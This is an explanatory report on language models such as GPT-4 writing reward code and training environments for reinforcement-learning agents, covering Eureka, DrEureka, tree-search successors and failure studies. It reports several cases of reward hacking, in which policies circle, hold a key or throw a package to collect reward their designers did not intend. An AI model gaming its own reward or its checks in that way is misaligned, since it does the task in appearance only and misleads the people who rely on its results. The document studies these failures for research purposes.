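# Language models writing reward functions and training environments for reinforcement-learning agents

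## Reinforcement learning and the parts a designer supplies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so as to score higher next time. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, game players and, more recently, language models that operate software. Training produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Somebody has to build the world in which the policy acts, write the rule that assigns the scores, and decide what counts as success. For a long time, human researchers did this work. Since about 2023, language models (the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) have taken over part of it, first by writing the scoring rules as program code and later by writing tasks and simulated worlds.

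Using language models to write reward functions and training environments is of practical interest because the work is slow and error-prone when people do it. People in AI safety also disagree about whether a system with no goals of its own could design training that produces systems that act towards goals. Judging either matter takes some knowledge of what a designer contributes.

### A key, a door and a goal

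In one example task, a simulated robot in a small grid of squares has to pick up a key, open a locked door and walk to a goal square on the other side. At each step the policy receives a description of the squares in view and picks one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) or done. The grid, its rules and the check for reaching the goal make up the environment. A reward function gives the policy a number after every step. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time.

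Training adjusts the policy to increase its return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.81. A new policy acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm runs it for many episodes and makes actions followed by higher returns more likely.

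The simplest reward for this task is sparse, meaning it is given only for success: 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. It describes the task exactly, but early in training it may provide nothing to learn from. A policy acting at random has to find the key, pick it up, get to the door, open it and reach the goal, all within one episode. Until that happens, every episode returns 0, and the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one action above another. If a random policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and training is limited to 3,000, the policy will never receive a reward in about three out of four training runs.

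Whether a sparse reward is enough can depend on the size of the grid. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained policies on this task for 3,000 episodes with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. With the sparse reward, the policies ended up succeeding 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid, but only 2.3% of the time on an 8×8 grid with the same key, door and goal.

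The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which also rewards partial progress, such as 0.2 for picking up the key. An agent acting at random picks up a key far more often than it completes the whole task, so the learning algorithm has rewards to learn from early on. Wang and colleagues' policies solved the 8×8 grid every time with a shaped reward that people had written and tuned by hand. But shaping does not always help. On another of their tasks, in which the robot must find its way through four rooms, the success rate was 27.2% with the sparse reward and 17.7% with the hand-made shaped one.

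### Shaping that leaves the task alone

Extra rewards can also change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016) gives an example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle must pass through several positions to reach a goal. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 while a move back still earns −1, so a bicycle that alternates between them gains 1 every two moves. Without discounting or a time limit, its total eventually exceeds what it could earn by reaching the goal.

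In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Wang and colleagues saw the key-and-door robot walk in circles too, under a reward that gave it 0.02 for every forward step, and it reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

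The repair is to charge for lost progress as well as paying for gains. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising that state is. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example, the potentials rise by 3 with each position, so a move forward gains 3 and a move back loses 3. The total reward for a round trip is −2, the same as before the designer changed the reward.

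Discounting makes the arithmetic slightly less obvious. For the robot, let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the potential be 0 without the key, 0.4 with the key, 0.8 once the door is open, and 0 again when the episode ends.

| Move | Potential before and after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0 to 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0 = +0.36 |
| Drop the key | 0.4 to 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.4 = −0.40 |
| Open the door | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.32 |
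| Reach the goal | 0.8 to 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 |

Picking up the key and dropping it again adds 0.36 − 0.9 × 0.40, which is zero. In a shorter version of the task with three moves (key, door, goal), the additions come to 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.32 − 0.81 × 0.80, which is also zero, so the episode keeps the return of 0.81 that it had under the sparse reward. The additions change the timing of the reward, so the policy now gets a signal at the key.

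A designer could instead give a plain bonus of 0.36 for every pick-up, with no penalty for dropping the key. Solving the task then returns 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.17. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the key returns 1.23 by the fifth pick-up, and the total keeps rising towards 1.9. If the episode is long enough, the best policy never opens the door.

The cancellation is general because, over an episode of N steps, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) write out the sum in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* and find that only γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains, which is the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. Because the policy influences where it ends but not where it starts, the potential must be zero in every state where an episode can stop, including by time-out. Otherwise the policy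 would be rewarded for being in a high-potential state when time ran out.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the original result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Potential-based shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. They also proved that any other form of bonus will change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment's rules and rewards can rely only on potential-based shaping.

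The guarantee covers what the best policy is, but not how quickly training finds it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learner on a 25×25 grid the ideal potential, equal to the true value of each square. It learned quickly when its initial estimates of Q were all 0, but when they were all 1, or all −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Most designers forgo the guarantee and write ad hoc bonuses for subgoals, which are easier to think up, then look at what the policy does.

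### Reward and fitness

To judge a policy's behaviour, the designer needs a measure of task success separate from the reward, called the fitness function. Total reward can't be used to compare two reward functions, because doubling every reward doubles the total even if the behaviour is the same. For the robot, the fitness function could be the share of episodes that end on the goal square.

The designer's job can be stated exactly as the reward design problem, which comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (versions from 2009 and 2010). *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system in which the language model GPT-4 writes rewards, adapts the problem to program code. Let A be the learning algorithm, so that A(R) is the policy that results from training with reward R in a given world. Let F be the fitness function, not the shaping bonus, which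 is also written F. The problem is to find, given a description of the task in words, the reward code R that maximises F(A(R)).

R and F are easy to confuse. The learning algorithm uses R at every step of training, while F is used to score the resulting policy. For example, R can reward the agent for picking up keys and opening doors even if F counts only arrivals at the goal. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, the designer can get a score from F only by submitting a trained policy, so each score requires a training run.

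Singh and colleagues frame the problem in evolutionary terms, hence the word "fitness". A sweet taste rewards an animal immediately, while natural selection depends on how many of its offspring survive. The test case was a grid with food in one place and water in another, where a simulated creature can eat only when it is not thirsty. Fitness is the number of steps it spends fed. The best reward they found penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being hungry alone (−0.01), so it favoured drinking, even though the fitness function gives drinking no weight.

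Fitness can also be an imperfect measure of what people want from the behaviour. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their task scores may have this problem, and that many open-ended tasks have no such score.

### How people do it

In the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. But when Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, they found that 92% had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error.

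They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, spend an hour designing a reward for the hungry and thirsty creature by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, so shaping was unnecessary, but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway. The final rewards of 53% failed to encode the task, because in at least some layouts of the grid the policy that maximised the reward did not maximise eating. Under one participant's reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink for ever. That participant had ranked the four conditions from worst to best and assigned numbers to match, including 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty.

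Booth and colleagues attribute such errors to the way most participants (83%) chose rewards, which was to judge how good each condition was in itself. The algorithm instead adds up rewards over time, so a small reward that recurs can outweigh a large one that takes many steps to earn. An hour on one toy problem is a narrow test, and people with weeks to spend on a real robot would presumably catch an error this visible. But they would also have many more than four numbers to set, and any of them could be wrong.

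A second difficulty in searching for R is that a reward that works well with one learning algorithm may fail with another. One participant's reward led to a cumulative fitness score of 232,055 under one standard algorithm and 107 under a second. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 reward functions by the fitness they produced, once with the discount factor γ at 0.99 and once at 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order). A reward is therefore good only relative to the A that will use it, which partly excuses trial and error.

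Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that checking whether a finished reward is correct is as hard as writing it. So designers work in an outer loop, in which they propose a reward, train a policy with it, evaluate the behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that the manual loop has long been jokingly called "graduate student descent", and compares automated versions of it.

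### Seven parts

The reward is the part that researchers have studied most, but it is one of several. Before the key-and-door robot can learn anything, a designer has to supply:

- a task, here reaching the goal square;
- a simulator, meaning the grid, its physics and the actions on offer;
- a reward function;
- a success check, from which the fitness score comes;
- an order of tasks, or curriculum, if the full task is too hard to start with (the 5×5 grid before the 8×8, for instance);
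- a learning algorithm and its settings, such as PPO with a particular γ;
- computing power, enough for thousands of episodes and for repeating the whole run whenever the reward changes.

Everything on this list except the computing power can be written as text. The task is a sentence or two, the curriculum is a list, and the simulator, reward, success check and learning algorithm are programs. Designers can usually use an existing algorithm, and often an existing simulator.

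In this report, a system is non-agentic if it answers or predicts but does not choose its outputs for their effects on the world. Whether a given language model is non-agentic is debatable, and may depend on what its operators have connected it to. If a non-agentic model can write the task, the reward, the success check and perhaps the simulator, while an ordinary script runs the training, then a system that only produces text can supply much of what is needed to make a policy that acts, step after step, to bring about a result.

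## Reward functions written as program code

Reward code is a reward function written as a program, usually a short one, that people can read and edit. A program for a walking robot might read the robot's forward speed and torso height from the simulator and combine them with weights into a single number. A language model writes such a program before training starts. The simulator then runs the code at every step, which takes almost no compute, and the policy learns without further use of the language model.

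### What else a language model can supply

A language model can also judge behaviour directly. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained policies on rewards from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A script prompted GPT-3 with the task description, the user's objective and a written description of an episode's outcome, followed by the question of whether the outcome met the objective. The reward was 1 for yes and 0 for no.

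One test used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The policy had to learn a particular user's preferences, such as refusing any offer below 30% of the money. GPT-3 could score offers accurately from a single example with a short explanation, but its accuracy fell by an average of 32% without the explanation. In a pilot study, ten users rated the policy trained on their own objective as better aligned with that objective than a policy trained on a different one.

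Using a language model as a judge suits objectives that are hard to express as a formula, such as negotiating in a "versatile" style, but the model has to answer queries during training. Even for a game that lasts one step, Kwon and colleagues queried GPT-3 in a batch and reused the saved answers because queries were expensive. A robot policy may need tens of millions of steps, which could require far more queries.

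Language to Rewards, a system that Yu and colleagues published in 2023, gives the model a narrower job. People first write a template for describing motions and a set of small reward functions with the numbers left blank. The model fills in the template, then, in a second query, turns the description into calls to those functions. It can reward only what the functions already cover. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the system to compare it with Eureka, its reward for making a humanoid run consisted of three calls, which set a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and an angle to the target of 0.

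In a different line of work, the model writes the program that controls the robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Code as Policies (2023), where a language model wrote Python that located objects, did some geometry and called ready-made movements, and nothing was trained. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) puts such systems, including recent self-improving ones like ENPIRE, in a separate family from those that write rewards. A control program can contain only what its author knows how to spell out, whereas the author of reward code has to recognise progress and can leave the movements to be found by trial and error.

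Text2Reward (Xie and colleagues, 2024) writes whole shaped rewards without a template. According to Li and colleagues, policies trained with these rewards did about as well as, or better than, policies trained with expert rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. But Text2Reward relied on people to watch the behaviour and comment on it before it could improve a reward. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit Eureka with the first fully automated version of this process of writing and improving rewards.

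### How Eureka searches

Eureka starts from a sentence describing the task, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the source code of the environment. The code names the quantities that the simulator tracks, which are the only ones a reward can use. A script cuts the code down to the part that computes the policy's observations, which saves space and leaves out any existing reward. The remaining instructions, which are the same for every task, tell the model not to invent variables and to return each component of the reward separately as well as the total.

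The March 2023 version of GPT-4 then generates 16 reward programs from this prompt. Some of the programs crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. The script trains a policy with each working reward, using PPO with the benchmark's own settings, and scores each policy with the fitness function. It keeps only the reward whose policy scores highest.

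The script then summarises the winning reward's training run as text, giving the value of every reward component, the fitness score and the episode length at ten points during training. It adds standard advice for GPT-4. If a component hardly changes, the learning algorithm is failing to optimise it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. GPT-4 should shrink any component that is much larger than the rest, and start again if the policy almost never succeeds. GPT-4 receives the winning reward and this text, but no earlier history, and writes 16 revisions.

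Five such rounds make up one run, and Eureka does five independent runs per task and keeps the best result. At 16 candidates per round, that makes 400 candidate rewards per task, or 11,600 over 29 tasks. Each run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so running all five in sequence for a single task could take almost five days.

GPT-4 itself never touches the policy, and the script decides which reward survives.

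### Two rewards and their edits

One of the published searches was for a running humanoid. Its first-round reward had a component that stayed at 0 throughout training, so GPT-4 dropped it and wrote

R = e^v + e^h,

where v is the robot's forward speed and h is the height of its torso. The resulting policy reached a fitness score of 3.79. The summary showed the speed component climbing from about 1 to 204, while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 noted that the height component had little effect, and in the third round it wrote

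R = e^(v/5) + e^(h/10) − e^(‖a‖/5),

where ‖a‖ measures how forcefully the robot acts. A speed that earned 200 under the old formula earns about 3 under the new one. The height component therefore goes from less than 2% of the speed component to more than a third of it. The score rose to 4.37. The fitness score alone would have told GPT-4 how well the policy ran, but not that one component had swamped the other.

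In a second example, the task is for a simulated hand to turn an object to a target orientation. The first reward was e^(−20d), where d is the mismatch between the current and target orientations, and the policy's fitness score (a count of successes in a row) reached 9.29. GPT-4 decided to discourage fast spinning. When the object's rate of spin ω was above 5, the new reward subtracted

e^(−10(ω − 5)).

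Above the threshold, this formula penalizes faster spins less, although GPT-4 described it as a penalty for large angular velocities. It subtracts almost 1 just above the threshold and less than 0.01 once ω passes 5.5.

The score still went up, to 10.43. The gain could be luck, since Eureka trains only one policy per candidate. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later trained five policies on this task with the same human-written reward, and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.23, slightly more than the gain from GPT-4's edit. Eureka selects rewards by results, so it can make progress even when GPT-4's explanation is wrong, and the explanations are therefore weak evidence of why a reward works.

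### What the 2023 results showed

The 29 tasks came from two public benchmarks. Nine were from Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors, and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to turning an object in a robotic hand with 20 controls. The other 20 required two hands for tasks such as stacking blocks, uncapping a pen or pouring from a kettle. Each task included a fitness function and a shaped reward written by researchers in the field.

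Ma and colleagues wrote in their summary that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, but that figure appears to include ties. In their detailed results, Eureka's rewards did as well as or better than the human ones on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine from Isaac Gym and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones), which is 83%.

They also reported an average improvement of 52%. For the Isaac Gym tasks, the scale behind this figure is

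(score − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

which gives 0 to a policy that does as well as one trained on the sparse reward and 1 to a policy that matches the human-written reward. The scale breaks down when those two rewards do about equally well. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, one Eureka reward scored 11.98. Gao and colleagues later measured success rates of 0.11 with the human reward and 0.04 with the sparse one, so any decent policy gets an enormous score there. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, which keeps the cabinet from dominating.

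A larger reservation is that the same fitness function selected Eureka's rewards and scored the final comparison. Eureka had up to 400 attempts at raising that score, while the human rewards were used as published. The people who wrote the human rewards had presumably gone through some trial and error, but not necessarily with the same measure in mind. The human rewards did have one advantage, because the benchmark's designers had tuned the PPO settings to work with them. Five fresh training runs for each final reward also removed some of the luck that comes from picking the best of many.

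GPT-4's first attempts were on average worse than the human-written rewards on both benchmarks, and Eureka surpassed those rewards only after several rounds of revision. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 by itself knew more about reward design than the experts did, because it compares an expert's finished reward with one produced using GPT-4, a fitness function and hundreds of training runs.

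Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complicated ones. On the kettle task its reward led to a success rate of 0.07, and its three-line humanoid reward did no better than the sparse one. When both had tried the same number of rewards, it did worse than even Eureka's first round, although its building blocks were modelled on the human-written rewards. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult, because they had to write the templates themselves for a wider range of robots than the original handled.

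To test the effect of revision, they compared two rounds of 16 rewards with a single round of 32. The single round did worse on both benchmarks, so revising a good reward helped more than generating more first attempts, at least with only 32 rewards in total. When they removed the component values from the summary and left only the fitness scores, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest losses on tasks with many moving parts. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 also lowered the scores, though they stayed at or above the human level on most Isaac Gym tasks.

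Eureka can also start from a reward function written by a person. On the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried this, the result beat both the human reward and the rewards Eureka wrote from scratch. On the kettle task, the human reward led to a success rate of 0.11, and one round of revision raised it to 0.91. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at combining them, which is consistent with the errors Booth and colleagues saw people make when setting only four numbers.

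### Pen spinning and a study of gaits

The best-known demonstration was a simulated five-fingered hand that spun a pen. Ma and colleagues designed a two-stage curriculum for it. They first had Eureka use GPT-4 to write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and trained a policy with it. They then trained the same policy, with the same reward, on a fixed sequence of orientations that together make up a spin. The policy learned to spin the pen many times in a row. Policies trained on only one of the two stages could not complete a single turn.

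The fitness function for the running humanoid measures forward speed, which leaves out much of what people want from a gait. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a version of the loop in which a person watched the robot and typed comments in everyday language, replacing the automatic summary. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round. Twenty students who had not worked on the project compared a video of the resulting policy with one of the best policy from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the gait shaped by comments, although it was somewhat slower and therefore had lower fitness.

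### From simulation to real robots

All of Eureka's policies ran in simulation. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to two inexpensive real robots, a four-legged Unitree Go1 and a robotic hand. The Go1 had to walk forward at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track, and a policy trained with plain Eureka did not walk at all.

This is probably because simulated motors do not wear out. A policy can often score higher in simulation by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search for the highest score favours rewards that do not penalise such behaviour. DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the prompt, asking GPT-4 to consider terms for stability and smoothness. Engineers could instead add a penalty to a finished reward, but too large a penalty would make the robot overly cautious. With the safety instruction, GPT-4 can balance the safety terms against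 the others as it writes the reward. A policy trained on the resulting reward, with no other preparation for the real world, walked at 1.21 metres per second.

The other preparation is domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies physical quantities such as friction, gravity and motor strength during training, so that the policy does not depend on exact values. A range that is too wide can make the task impossible to learn, so DrEureka first tests its existing policy while changing one quantity at a time, to find the values at which the policy still succeeds. GPT-4 receives these limits, chooses which quantities to vary and usually narrows the ranges. In one reply it picked the lower half of the range for bounciness, on the grounds that the task did not involve bouncing. GPT-4 writes 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers train a policy with each and test all of them on the robot.

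| Reward and randomisation ranges | Speed on the real Go1 (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka's reward, no randomisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka's reward, GPT-4's ranges without the limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka's reward, random ranges within the limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka's reward, human-designed ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
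| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka in full, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka in full, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the safety instruction fairly well, since neither policy used randomisation. The robot walked only with the instruction, though this is one robot and one task. Without the measured limits, 15 of GPT-4's 16 sets of ranges produced jerky and dangerous movements, many of which tripped the motors' protective cut-out. General knowledge of physics was therefore not enough without measurements from the simulator.

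With human-designed ranges, DrEureka's reward and the human-designed reward performed almost identically (1.35 and 1.32). Most of DrEureka's lead over the human design therefore seems to come from its ranges, which are part of the environment, not the reward. Eurekaverse, also from 2024, has a language model write the terrain as well.

The best policy's lead is also partly due to selection, because the researchers found it by testing 16 policies on the real track, while the human design had a single configuration. The average of 1.66 is the fairer figure. On the robotic hand, which had 20 seconds to rotate a cube, the best policy turned it 9.39 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human design. The average policy turned it 4.67 radians, with a wide spread, and was more likely to drop the cube. Ma and colleagues consider the ranking less important than the fact that the designs worked on real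 hardware.

They also tried a task with no existing human design, in which the Go1 balances and walks on an inflated yoga ball. The simulator could not model the soft ball accurately. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds, with a tether to catch it. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes over grass and pavement, even as the ball lost air.

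### Searching more cleverly

Researchers have since tried to get more out of each training run. Eureka keeps only the best reward of each round, and so may throw away an idea that needed one more edit. Gao and colleagues replaced this procedure with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. In their system, RF-Agent, every reward is a node in a tree, and its revisions are its children. To decide which branch to extend, a script moves down the tree, choosing at each level the child with the highest value of

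(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ(√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N) + v).

Q reflects the fitness of a reward and of the best rewards descended from it. N counts visits to the node, so the square root is larger for branches the search has visited less often. The term v is the language model's estimate of whether the reward could produce expert behaviour, which helps early on, when nearly all the fitness scores are close to zero. The weight λ shrinks over time, so the search shifts from exploring to concentrating on the best branches.

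The model also receives more varied instructions than in Eureka. Depending on the step, the instruction is to change a reward's structure, adjust its weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason about the sequence of edits so far, or try something different from the existing rewards.

MLREF, developed by Liu and colleagues, builds each reward as a weighted sum of named modules, such as one for grip and one for speed, and keeps the modules in a shared pool from round to round. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite a module. Each module's weight depends partly on the language model's assessment and partly on how strongly the module's value correlated with the policy's performance during training. If every new version of the pool does clearly worse than the best so far, the script returns to the previous pool.

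Both papers report large gains over Eureka with about 80 candidate rewards per method. Their averages for seven Isaac Gym tasks use the same normalised scale as before, but without the upper limit of 3, so the cabinet task affects them disproportionately. The last column of the table leaves that task out and is calculated from the per-task scores in the two papers.

| Study and language model | Method | Average over seven tasks | Average without the cabinet |
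|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

Tree search helped the small model, GPT-4o-mini, considerably, but its advantage was much smaller with the stronger GPT-4o. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from 2026, the simple 2023 procedure, Eureka, has the highest average of the three methods when the cabinet task is excluded. MLREF solved that task almost perfectly, with a success rate of 0.997 against 0.701 for RF-Agent and 0.397 for Eureka, and this result accounts for most of the reported 25% improvement.

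Results on the two-handed tasks are also mixed. MLREF has the highest average success rate, 0.708 against 0.664 for Eureka, but the best result on only two of ten tasks. For picking up an object and placing it in a bucket, Eureka succeeded 71% of the time and RF-Agent 18%. With GPT-4o-mini, Gao and colleagues had found that RF-Agent did better than Eureka, which failed to reach even half of the human level on that task. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o in MLREF cut its score on three test tasks to 41% of the full system's, while removing the module pool cut it to 73%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a wider comparison at matched budgets, also found few clear differences between methods. On these benchmarks, the choice of language model to write the rewards seems to have mattered more than how the search was organised.

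Gao and colleagues also report results for Eureka using GPT-4o and one search of 80 candidates, instead of the best of five searches used for its 2023 record. Eureka's rewards scored below the human ones on two of the seven tasks: making a four-legged "ant" run (5.77 against 6.75) and making the humanoid run (5.44 against 5.89).

### A judge in place of the fitness function

All of these searches need someone to supply a fitness function, and they can go wrong if it omits part of the task. In one simulated task, a humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The benchmark measures success only by where the package ends up. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found that Eureka's policy threw the package to the target, which can look the same as a careful push in Eureka's numerical summary.

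In the RDA system, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a component for each. After training, the model uses videos of the policy to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and generates an explanation for each score. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score, without using the fitness function, and uses the explanations to guide the next revision.

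In the package task, an early policy delivered the package every time, but by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and rewrote the subtask to require both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so that reward dropped to zero if either hand came off. Over five rounds, the policy's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

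Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 16 tasks, using the same language model and amount of training for both. On 12 short tabletop tasks, the two scored similarly for following the instruction, with 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka. The gap was wider on four longer humanoid tasks, where RDA scored 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, though RDA completed the tasks slightly less often. Human-written rewards scored 0.25 on those four tasks and rarely led to success. When Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one by one on two of the tasks, the video analysis raised the score by far the most, from 0.35 to 0.82.

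In RDA, the language model decides what counts as good behaviour, a job that people did in Eureka. A person still writes the instruction, but the model's errors of judgement now affect which reward is kept. The evaluation has a weakness like that of Eureka's 83% figure. GPT-5 chose RDA's rewards by how well the videos matched the instruction, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the final policies on nearly the same question, while Eureka's search had a different target.

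## Where model-written rewards succeed and where they fail

An automated search can produce a good policy even if the language model is a poor reward designer, because one lucky reward is enough when a script picks the best of 16 attempts per round. The final score can also be misleading, since a policy may score highly without behaving as intended. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to both problems. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, by Wang and colleagues, mostly uses small grid tasks, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers 21 simulated robot tasks.

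### How a small bonus takes over

Reward hacking often occurs because an unintended behavior earns more total reward than the intended one. Suppose a designer gives the key-and-door robot 0.2 for every step in which it holds the key, and 1 for reaching the goal. A policy that picks up the key and stands still for 100 steps earns 20. A policy that reaches the goal in 20 steps ends the episode there, so it earns at most 4 for holding the key, plus 1 for finishing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the gap narrows, but standing still returns about 12.7 and finishing only about 4.5.

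Language models do write bonuses of this kind. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs on the 8×8 grid, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote a reward that gave the robot 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 100 steps therefore earned 1, as much as reaching the goal. After a short training run with this reward, the policy succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku then replaced the per-step bonus with one for getting further across the grid than before, which raised the success rate to 67%. After two more revisions, a full training run ended with a 99% success rate.

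A one-time bonus cannot accumulate this way, but rewarding only one or two milestones may give the agent too little guidance. Each added shaping term also gives the policy something new to exploit (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026).

### What goes wrong in a first attempt

Wang and colleagues often found what they call reward flooding in reward functions that Haiku wrote in a single attempt. In reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. Haiku also misread the environment's interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions or using variables that the environment does not provide. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the policy, though this problem is hard to distinguish from training that failed for another reason.

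The remedy is to debug the reward like a program. A script trains a policy with the new reward for 500 episodes and checks the result against fixed rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the policy succeeds less than 20% of the time, the script warns of reward hacking. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. Haiku gets the warning, the figures, its old code and a list of common mistakes, and can revise the reward up to three times before a full run of 3,000 episodes.

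The table gives the average success rate over ten runs, in per cent. In KeyCorridor, the robot has to search for the key to a locked room. In LavaGap, it has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava.

| Task | No shaping | Haiku, one attempt | Haiku, with revision | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Key and door, 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
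| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On KeyCorridor, the revised rewards beat the human-written one by a wide margin, although results varied a lot between runs. On LavaGap, Haiku's first attempts did much worse than no shaping at all, and revision recovered only part of the loss. The policy can already learn something from the sparse reward on LavaGap, so a badly chosen bonus probably does more harm there. On another task, in which the robot must also move a ball out of the way, no reward raised the success rate above 1%.

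### Model, prompt or loop

To separate the effect of the reward from luck in training, Wang and colleagues took five of Haiku's rewards and trained a policy with each from five random starting points. On the 8×8 grid, the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%) and the starting point for none of it. The reward accounted for about half of the variation on KeyCorridor and only 7% on a task with a one-legged hopping robot, though these estimates are very uncertain. Rewriting the reward is of little use for the hopping robot, where the default reward led to a score of 882 and the revised rewards to 525 after the same number of episodes.

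Much of the gain from 58.3% to 97.6% on the 8×8 grid came from a general list of common mistakes that people had written in advance and only the revising model saw. When Haiku could revise but saw only the success rate and average reward, it reached 68.6% on the 8×8 grid and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list, still without specific warnings, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%.

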